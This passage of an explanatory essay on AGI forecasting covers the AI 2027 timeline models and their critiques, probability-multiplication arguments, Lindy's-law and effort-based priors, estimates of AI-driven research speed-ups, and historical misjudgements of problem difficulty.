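Lifland's table has no separate row for a missing breakthrough. If progress requires an idea that nobody has had, the time to find it mostly has to fit under "anything else", to which he gave about half a year, or two and a half years at the top of his 80% range. The pace of 2024 includes some discovery, since reasoning training arrived that year. But using that pace for every row assumes that such discoveries will keep coming at the same rate, and Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagree about whether they will.

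### Criticism and revision

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the simulation's code and found that the simulation does not use the S-shaped curve (*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal, 2025). The forecasters entered their own ranges for when RE-Bench would saturate. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. The forecasters' write-up listed these ranges, but a reader could easily have thought they came from the curve.

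The curve was weak evidence in any case, because Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that scores would level off around 2.0. When titotal instead estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit suggested that models had nearly reached it. With a ceiling of 1.4, models would never saturate the benchmark. For the gaps, titotal saw no good way to validate guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, another author of the scenario, replied that they would fix several mistakes, and they paid titotal $500 for finding them. They conceded that the model might be better without RE-Bench. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged another bug, which had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before superhuman coders arrived and had made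 the median forecast about nine months too early.

*Comments on AI 2027* raises a different objection, which would apply even if the code were perfect: people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so they discover more gaps once they have crossed the original ones. Patel had the same experience with Gemini 3. Someone replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the final goal, but granted that people once thought solving chess would require AGI. FutureSearch's forecasters accepted the date for RE-Bench but argued in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that a system that saturates it might be very far from a superhuman coder. Their estimates for the gaps total 32 months more than Lifland's, mostly because they allowed more time for work without tests, for large codebases and for the unknown.

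The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) extends METR's measurements of "time horizon" rather than adding up a list as the group's earlier model did. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. The forecast also depends on a guess at how long that horizon must be before AI could replace a company's coding staff. With median settings, the earlier model predicted superhuman coders in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted them in 2032. The group attributed the shift mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and said this modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

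A single guess now covers everything on the list, and it is hard to make. For a simpler forecast in April 2025, Lifland put the required horizon at ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic put it at six weeks. The shape of the trend is uncertain too. Titotal fitted two curves to METR's data about equally well, but by 2030 one gives a horizon of a few months and the other an infinite horizon.

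By August 2026 the group agreed that this was a serious weakness. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds two other measures of progress: the leading company's revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2 and thought full automation would correspond to about 20. He expected uplift minus one to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in spring 2028.

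That date depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4 in an internal survey. The same calculation gives almost four years starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. Kokotajlo was struck that all three yardsticks produced nearly the same date, but he chose the settings for all three, and the update says its authors may have leaned towards what they already believed. He also drew on a comparison that found events moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in the 2027 scenario.

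METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts that level of automation in late 2032, using a simplified version of the group's model and deliberately conservative assumptions. It too extends current growth in computing power and methods, so it provides less independent support than a second model might seem to. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, complain that influential models in this field lack independent validation and that few forecasts have reached their target dates. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, and RAND researchers checked it.

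Unlike a single trend, the original list can still show where a forecast went wrong. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 models would manage easily checked programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, far beyond the month-long tasks in Lifland and Jurkovic's first row. Yet Redwood put the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. If both judgements are right, the first gap was smaller than it looked, and much of the difficulty lies in the later gaps, where nobody supplies a test. FutureSearch had allowed three times as long as Lifland for the step to working without a supplied test.

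### Multiplying the steps

Lists can also produce very low probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) names ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimates the chance of each, given the ones before it. Its bar is higher than AGI defined as matching people at cognitive work, because "transformative AGI" must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must have deployed it at scale.

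| Required step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
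| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Splitting an event into steps shouldn't change its probability if every estimate is right. A 50% chance can be one step at 50% or ten steps at 93.3% each. But 80% sounds like a confident estimate for almost any uncertain step, however small. At 80% each, five steps give 33%, ten give 11% and twenty give 1%. Someone could therefore lower a forecast by dividing the same work into more steps, without learning anything new about AI.

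Correlation between the steps makes a larger difference. For example, AI research might be in a good world, where each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, or an equally likely bad world, where each has a 10% chance. The chance that all ten succeed is then about 17%, or half of 0.9¹⁰. Each step has a 50% chance on its own, but multiplying ten of those gives only 0.1%. That figure is too low because it ignores what earlier successes reveal. Success at the first step is strong evidence of being in the good world, so if each earlier step has succeeded, the second has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the rest about 90%.

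Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this trap. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. They also thought such a world would face a higher risk of war and regulation, a correlation that lowers the product instead of raising it. So their estimate can't be dismissed just because it multiplies probabilities. Its accuracy depends on whether the individual probabilities are right and whether each step is required.

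The 16% for running costs lowers the overall forecast most. It rests on an estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's expectation that hardware will become at most about a hundred times more efficient in 15 years. Greenblatt's figure of 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime is equivalent to a few hundred trillion a second, roughly a million times lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of their brain estimate, and Greenblatt's figure falls outside that range. Better software can also reduce running costs. Lifland and Jurkovic cite measurements in which the price of a given level of performance on various tests fell by a median of 50-fold a year. Those tests cover far less than a whole job, but such a fall is hard to reconcile with a forecast that depends so heavily on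 chips.

The requirement that AGI learn faster than people is also questionable. A company could let one system learn a trade at human speed and then copy it, as Patel expects for continual learning. That would take up some of the years before 2043, but the company wouldn't need a way to make AGI learn faster than people, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of being invented.

Only the first two rows are about missing research ideas, and their combined probability is 24%. Most of the drop from 24% to 0.4% comes from costs, factories, robots and politics, so someone could accept the 0.4% and still think the remaining breakthroughs are fairly easy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders begin their explanation of the number in each of the first two rows with "Hard to say."

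## How long might a breakthrough of unknown difficulty take?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that someone would invent the algorithms for AGI by 2043, based on little except their own judgement. Other forecasters have tried to avoid judging the solution. They estimate how much longer the search should take using only how long people have been searching or how much effort they have spent.

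### The age of the last advance

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the simplest calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He used Lindy's law, the rule that something should last about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expected about nine more years before an advance that changes the field as much. He dates deep learning to 2010, so he expected about 16 years before an advance that large.

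Alexander was writing for people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. He estimated a 25% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one as big as deep learning within five. Many people who think language models can reach AGI without a new paradigm expect it at about the same time.

His percentages follow from assuming that we are at a random point in the gap between one advance and the next. The share of the gap that has already passed, *f*, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the last advance is *a* years old, the whole gap lasts *a*/*f* years. More than *t* years remain only if *f* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*), which has probability *a*/(*a* + *t*). With *a* = 9, the chance that no advance arrives is 9/12 over three years and 9/18 over nine, so the chance that one does is 25% within three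 years and 50% within nine.

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Reasoning training (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |

For anyone who ranks reasoning training with the transformer, as Newman did, the bottom row applies and puts the next such advance about two years away. The formula does not determine which row to use. The last column shows that the same assumptions that make a breakthrough by 2029 fairly likely also leave a 10% chance that nothing as large as the transformer arrives for 81 years.

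The rule also uses only the most recent gap. Alexander's formula follows if advances arrive at random at a steady but unknown rate, and we know only that the last one came nine years ago. But his list of landmarks has four entries since 2010 (deep learning, the transformer, training on human feedback and reasoning training). If all four count equally, the chance of no new advance within *t* years becomes (16/(16 + *t*))⁴. The median wait is then three years, with a 90% chance of one within 12.

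If AGI needs two more advances, the upper end of Yudkowsky's guess, the wait is much longer. If we again assume that advances arrive at a steady but unknown rate, the chance of two within a given time is the square of the chance of one. The chance of two transformer-sized advances within three years is therefore about 6%, and the median wait for both is about 22 years.

One reason to distrust all of these numbers is that people ask about the next breakthrough mostly when the field is exciting, not at random moments. A day after a breakthrough, the formula would give even odds of another within one more day. If none has arrived by 2029, the median wait will have grown from nine years to 12. A more basic problem is that the next advance as large as the transformer may not be the one AGI needs. It could make video models far better without helping AI learn on the job.

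### Would companies switch quickly?

Alexander thought the wait would be shorter than Lindy's law implies. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he attributed most of that time to building up computing power, which companies now have. He also argued that companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. If the models stopped improving, he expected "a few months of confusion" while companies tried existing proposals, and then progress would resume where it had stopped.

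Some of his readers at Astral Codex Ten doubted that the switch would be so easy. One cited Byrnes, the advocate of a brain-like paradigm, as arguing that a system that keeps learning has to be built that way from the start, and that reasoning training can't turn a model that learned by imitation into one. If so, companies could reuse their chips but not their models. The same reader added that companies are in a race and are probably already working on every approach they can think of, including at Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.

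Another reader thought continual learning was missing mostly for commercial reasons. Companies replace their models every few months, and each customer would need a separate copy that had to start learning again after every upgrade. Someone else imagined a system that learns 100 times more slowly than a person. Nobody would buy it, because an employer would have to demonstrate a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten. A new paradigm could therefore work for some time before it became useful.

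OpenAI took only ten months to turn its reasoning prototype into a product, which suggests that a company can move fast once it has something that works. This supports part of Alexander's claim, but the claim also depends on one of the existing proposals working, and researchers have set some of those aside because they didn't work.

### When nobody knows the difficulty within a factor of ten

Years are a crude measure of a search, because ten people and ten thousand people can both spend a year on it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measured the search in resources instead. In his model, a problem's difficulty *D* is the amount of resources people must spend to solve it, and they get nothing until they have spent that much. He was interested in problems such as fusion power or superintelligence, where nobody knows *D* even to within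 a factor of ten.

One way to represent this ignorance is to spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that every tenfold range gets the same share. Suppose the difficulty is between 1 and 10⁶ units of effort. There are six tenfold ranges, each with a one-in-six chance of containing the true difficulty. If the field has already put in 10³ units without success, that rules out the lower three ranges, and each of the upper three now has a one-in-three chance.

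Doubling the total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units covers 30% of the next range, because the logarithm of 2 is 0.30. The chance of success is therefore 30% of one third, or about 10%. In general, multiplying the effort spent so far, *z*, by a factor *m* succeeds with probability log *m* / log(*y*/*z*), where *y* is the greatest difficulty considered possible. For an even chance of success, total effort would have to reach about 32 times what everyone has spent so far, enough to cover half of the remaining logarithmic scale.

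The result depends heavily on the upper limit. The same doubling has a 5% chance of success if the difficulty could be as high as 10⁹, and a 30% chance if it can't exceed 10⁴.

Cotton-Barratt also considered someone who knows too little to name any limits. That person's beliefs should follow a Pareto distribution, in which, if the effort spent on a problem grows by a factor of *m*, the chance that the problem remains unsolved is *m*⁻ᵅ. With α = 1, doubling the effort gives a 50% chance of success, which is Lindy's law with effort in place of years. With α = 0.15, doubling gives the same 10% as the example above. This reasoning doesn't determine α. Cotton-Barratt suggested estimating it from a wide range of solved problems, but thought most people would find it easier to guess an upper limit.

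He did not want anyone to apply the model blindly. Some problems are impossible, and some require a large, predictable amount of routine work. People can also often see that success is not close. Nobody thinks another $100 spent on fusion today might produce a working reactor by tonight, although the formula gives that a tiny chance. Near-term success is harder to rule out for a missing idea in AI, because a researcher could have the idea at any time and test a small version cheaply.

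### Counting the failures since 1956

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied similar reasoning to AGI as a whole. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and had since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

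He began with a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If each year counts as an attempt, the 64 failures up to 2020 give a chance of 1/66 for the following year. The chance of a success within the 16 years to 2036 is 20%.

Davidson rejected that number because the rule, applied in 1956, would have given an absurd 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten. He replaced the 50% with a starting chance based on other technologies that a serious field had set out to build, and on inventions that transformed work and society. He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. At the speed of learning he preferred, a starting chance of 1/*X* falls to 1/(*X* + *n*) after *n* failures.

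A starting chance of 1/300 thus falls only to 1/364 after 64 years of failure, which gives a 4% probability of AGI by 2036. Starting at 1/100 gives 9%. This is Lindy's law again, except that the search counts as 363 years old instead of 64. The extra years represent how hard AGI would have seemed before anybody tried. They are also why Davidson concludes that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI soon. Anyone who now thinks AGI by 2036 is very unlikely must have started out expecting the search to take centuries.

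Besides treating each year as an attempt, Davidson also counted each fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, or in the computing power used for the largest systems. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic scale, on which proportional increases matter. Because both quantities were growing quickly, many more attempts would fit into the years before 2036.

| What counts as an attempt | Low starting chance | Central | High |
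|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's overall estimate, which also allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He meant the result as a starting point for people who have seen language models. It shouldn't be quoted as a current forecast, because the person in isolation has never seen one.

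The method would also apply quite differently to a single breakthrough. AI researchers have never built AGI, on most definitions, but they have made several large advances since 1956. Someone forecasting the next advance as large as the transformer would have successes to count as well as failures, and could not defend a starting chance as low as 1 in 300.

### What evolution shows about difficulty

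Evolution might offer another way to put an upper bound on the difficulty. It produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so engineers, who understand some things, should be able to do it with less effort. But Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* points out that any creature able to ask the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens.

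Suppose intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten, or on one in a trillion. In a large enough universe, it would evolve somewhere in either case, and any intelligent creatures would find that it had evolved on their own planet. By this reasoning, our own existence doesn't tell us which rate is correct. Some philosophers reply that we should favour the higher rate because it would produce more observers like us, and there is no agreement on which reasoning is right.

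Evidence from other animals is harder to dismiss with this objection. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all fairly intelligent, although their last common ancestor resembled a flatworm. In slides for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman concluded that that level of intelligence can evolve relatively easily from such an ancestor. Human intelligence may then also be easy to evolve. But the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a person could still be very hard, or the ancestor could have had an unusually extensible brain of a kind that almost never evolves.

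That last possibility resembles the view that AI is missing one paradigm and the rest is scaling. If the ancestor's brain was the lucky discovery, the later evolution of clever animals is weak evidence of how hard it would be to find such a design again.

Evolution is better evidence that AGI is possible than that anyone will find it soon. Repeating evolution's search by brute force would eventually produce AGI, but it would take an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that matching evolution would take more than a century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, according to the encyclopedia entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*. At one doubling every two years, a century brings 50 doublings. The computing used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year, or two doublings, and at that rate would double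 50 times in 25 years if spending could keep up.

### From effort to years

The wait also depends on how fast effort grows. The next table shows the wait at different growth rates for the example in which even odds require about 32 times the effort spent so far.

| Growth in yearly effort | Total effort doubles in | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|
| None, ten years into the search | 10 years | 306 years |
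| 7% a year | 10 years | 51 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 4 years |

Something like the middle row happened in the chip industry. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Chips kept improving steadily because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every other industry and product they examined.

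Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that "harder" depends on what counts as equal progress. After 25 doublings, a chip is over 30 million times as dense as it was at the start, so the next doubling adds over 30 million times as much density as the first did. Measured by added density, each researcher now achieves far more than in 1970. Newman and his commenters ran into the same problem when they counted breakthroughs.

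Alexander argues that even if the easy ideas have gone, fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. AI has certainly gained researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

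But growing effort shortens the wait only if it goes toward the right problem. The staff figures include people who do no research, and Alexander argues that companies won't pursue new paradigms while scaling works. If he's right, most of the new researchers are improving language models, and the search for a successor is growing much more slowly than total staff. He can't consistently argue that the hiring boom shortens the wait for a new paradigm and that hardly anyone is looking for one.

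It is also unclear how much of the recent progress came from discoveries of that kind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the threefold yearly gains in efficiency mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, traced most of the gains they measured to the transformer and one corrected scaling rule. If Genewein and colleagues are right, adding researchers should help a good deal, since many people can work on different small changes at the same time.

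Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year. In their model, progress slows if the inputs stop growing. No company can triple its staff every year for long, since ten years of tripling would multiply it by 59,000. Research inputs could keep growing at anything like this rate only if AI did the research.

### How much research AI already does

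Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code and that its engineers could no longer review the code as fast as Claude wrote it (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit how fast the whole can go. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher's work overall becomes only 1.8 times faster.

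Cunningham and colleagues collect other measures from the companies. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

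OpenAI's number is less impressive than it sounds. A share can't exceed 100%, so AI coding must have used at most 1% of the research computing six months earlier. The number also measures how much computing OpenAI uses for AI coding rather than how much the coding helps. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, though a test of its own product, is more interesting because it concerns judgement, which many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected to be hardest for AI.

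An outside test gave a much less favourable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors to investigate each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper.

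The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the study's collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in errors. The agents' starting hypotheses resembled the authors'. But both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The problems came mostly from how the agents handled their ideas. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small tests that could not have settled whether they were right, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, often for reasons the human authors later gave too, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

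Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. The study predates Astra, so newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

### Can the help feed on itself?

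If better AI makes researchers more productive, they will build better AI sooner, which will make them more productive still. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether this loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured AI with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7.

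In their model, making methods about 15% more efficient adds roughly one point to the index. They also estimate that increasing research effort by a given percentage eventually makes methods more efficient by about the same percentage. So if one extra point makes research 15% more productive, that gain eventually produces the next point, and the process sustains itself.

They then checked this against past progress. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff did become four times as productive between the two releases, that is a gain of about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

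The loop still helps below the threshold. At 9%, each point produces about 0.6 of another, which produces 0.36 of another, and so on. A one-time gain would eventually level off at about two and a half times its original size. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number" for this kind of process, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. When it is above 1, the effects of small improvements compound. Under the paper's model, AI could pass this point before anybody notices an acceleration, and fast progress alone would not prove that it had.

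The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from giving little measurable help to giving a lot, so the most recent data points are probably more informative. Two of the paper's authors described their calibration as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The length of each turn of the loop also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the most extreme kind of growth, which would reach infinity at a fixed date, is possible only if that length quickly shrinks towards zero, which it can't do while a new model takes weeks to train.

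The computing power needed for experiments may limit progress more than labour does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. No one knows how far clever planning can substitute for experiments, and one attempt to estimate this from company data was inconclusive.

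### Carrying out ideas or finding them

All of these measures concern research in general, most of which goes into improving existing models. An AI that greatly speeds up those improvements might do little to speed up the search for a new paradigm. Suppose the next paradigm would take nine years at the present pace, and that engineering and experiments make up two thirds of the work. If AI does that part ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the next paradigm would take 3.6 years. If engineering and experiments make up only one third, it would take 6.3 years, and at least six however fast AI does that part.

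Nobody has measured these shares. Demski believes that many good ideas are already published but untested. If so, the share of engineering would be large. But agents testing those ideas could wrongly reject some of them. In the NeurIPS test, agents gave up on ambitious ideas after a small test went badly, and an advance that helps only at scale will often look bad in a small test.

Anthropic thinks efficiency will most likely keep rising while people keep control of the direction of research, according to The Decoder. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. This would help a great deal with testing new paradigms if those people chose to test them, but the same 100 people would still have to decide what is worth testing.

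Cunningham and colleagues think AI could speed up narrow, measurable improvements but be less effective at the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. But they also describe how an AI optimized only for higher test scores might still discover a method for learning from far fewer examples and updating itself during use, which would be close to what Benson-Tilsen and Patel say is missing.

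Learning from few examples is more likely to come about this way than learning a job over six months, because a computer can score each attempt by training a small model on less text and testing it. Attempts at learning a job take much longer to score, and someone has to decide what counts as doing the job well.

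## Why is difficulty hard to see before the solution is found?

Any estimate of when a breakthrough will come includes a guess about how hard the missing idea will be to find. Mathematicians have made such guesses for much longer than AI researchers have, and their guesses are easier to check because a mathematical problem keeps the same wording until somebody solves it.

### A route nobody has travelled

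In a lecture at Göttingen around 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert discussed three problems that are simple to state and very hard to solve. Mathematicians had recently made a lot of progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and Hilbert hoped to live to see it proved. Fermat's Last Theorem seemed to him to need entirely new methods, but he thought the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof. The third problem was to show that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Hilbert said nobody present would live to see that proved.

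Hilbert ranked the difficulty of three problems exactly backwards. He expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved first, then Fermat's last theorem, and then the question of whether 2^√2 is transcendental. Mathematicians proved that 2^√2 is transcendental about ten years after his prediction. They proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open in October 2026.

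The story comes from Carl Ludwig Siegel, who attended the lecture as a student. Constance Reid published it in her 1970 biography of Hilbert, so it rests on one listener's memory of a remark from half a century earlier. There is written evidence for Hilbert's view of the third problem in the story. He included a more general version in the list of problems he presented in Paris in 1900, and Scientific American quotes him calling the proof "very difficult". Aleksandr Gelfond proved the general version in 1934. A problem on the same list about the densest way to stack spheres seemed more direct, but it was not solved until 1998. Hilbert's optimism about the Riemann hypothesis is harder to confirm. The magazine repeats another story, in which he said that if he woke after 1,000 years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved it.

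Hilbert could judge only the routes that mathematicians knew in 1920. But a problem is only as hard as its easiest route, which may be one that nobody has thought of. Suppose a problem has ten routes, and each independently has a 10% chance of being easy. An expert who examines one of them will probably find it hard, and will be right about that route. Yet the chance that at least one of the ten is easy is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

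The same arithmetic applies to optimists. If the only route has ten stages, each with a 10% chance of hiding a serious obstacle, the chance of meeting at least one is also 65%. Someone who hasn't solved the problem can therefore overestimate or underestimate its difficulty, and thinking harder about the known part of the route won't help much.

### Taking a first step for part of the journey

If Siegel's account is right, Hilbert judged the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis by recent progress on it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onward, called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy: assuming that an early success covers a meaningful share of the distance. He compared it to climbing a tree and claiming progress toward the moon.

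Machine translation is a clear case. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. The researchers thought they might solve the problem within three to five years. In 1966, a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was still slower and worse than human translation, and most of the funding stopped. The demonstration had used a small vocabulary and carefully chosen sentences, so it avoided the main difficulty: the meaning of most words depends on context.

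Self-driving cars followed a similar course. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay on Newman's blog Second Thoughts, argues that some problems reveal their full size only as people solve parts of them. A car has to stay in its lane before anyone can find out how it copes with windblown trash, and it has to drive many miles before it meets a fire scene. The essay's author knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Sixteen years after a successful race for driverless cars in 2007, the technology was still not ready for general use, but Waymo has since opened driverless taxi services in several American cities.

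The essay used this argument to put AGI decades away, but the fallacy doesn't support that estimate. If a first step doesn't show how much of the distance is left, it can't show that a lot is left. Dreyfus dismissed the chess programs of the mid-1960s and lost a game to one in 1967.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

People also judge a task's difficulty by how hard they find it themselves. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it tiring.

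Moravec's paradox helps explain why robots that can fold laundry have taken longer to develop than programs that can pass exams, but it doesn't always hold. Recognising objects in photographs is effortless for people and evolved long ago, yet neural networks became good at it soon after 2012, once researchers had enough labelled pictures.

Researchers have also wrongly expected some language and math tasks to need new ideas. In 2012, Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, given "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too big," the program must say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. They thought this would require common sense and could not be done by picking up patterns in text. By 2019, language models trained to predict text, with some extra training on similar questions, answered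 about 90% correctly. In 2022, Levesque's two colleagues and other researchers acknowledged in a paper that the models had passed the test, though they didn't accept that the models had common sense.

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition mathematics problems on which language models scored between 3 and 7%. They extrapolated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, so they thought the field would probably need new algorithms. In June 2022, Google's Minerva reached 50% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. Google had further trained an existing language model on mathematical text, prompted it to write out its steps, and taken the most common of many answers. If writing out steps, known as chain of thought, counts as a breakthrough, Hendrycks and colleagues were arguably right that the field needed a new idea, but that idea was published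 within a year of MATH.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised OpenAI's researchers too. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a test of simple word problems from five years ago, on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60% and OpenAI's model scored 55%, a result that thrilled the researchers. Many people then expected mathematics to be among the last fields AI would change. Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check the answers. But this has little effect on how hard people find a problem, so mathematicians had no reason to consider it when judging how long their own work would remain safe.

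### Ideas that wait for computers and data

An idea can also be right and still fail for lack of resources. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network, a design that looks for the same small patterns all over an image, to read handwritten digits. Training took three days. When Andrej Karpathy reproduced the experiment in 2022, training took about 90 seconds on his laptop. The network that started the deep learning boom in 2012 used the same basic idea with far more images and much faster processors.

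Many researchers once decided that neural networks were a dead end. Geoffrey Hinton later listed four reasons why the networks of the 1980s had disappointed: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers had chosen bad starting values for the parameters, and they had used the wrong function inside the artificial neurons. The computer industry and the internet eventually solved the first two problems, while a researcher could have corrected the last two in an afternoon. Nobody watching a network fail in 1990 could tell which of the four problems was responsible or how long it would take to fix.

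If computers double in speed every two years, an experiment that would take 1,000 days today would take about one day in 20 years. Some of the untested proposals Demski had in mind may need faster computers before anyone can test them. Until then, they look much like proposals that will never work.

### Overlooked after publication

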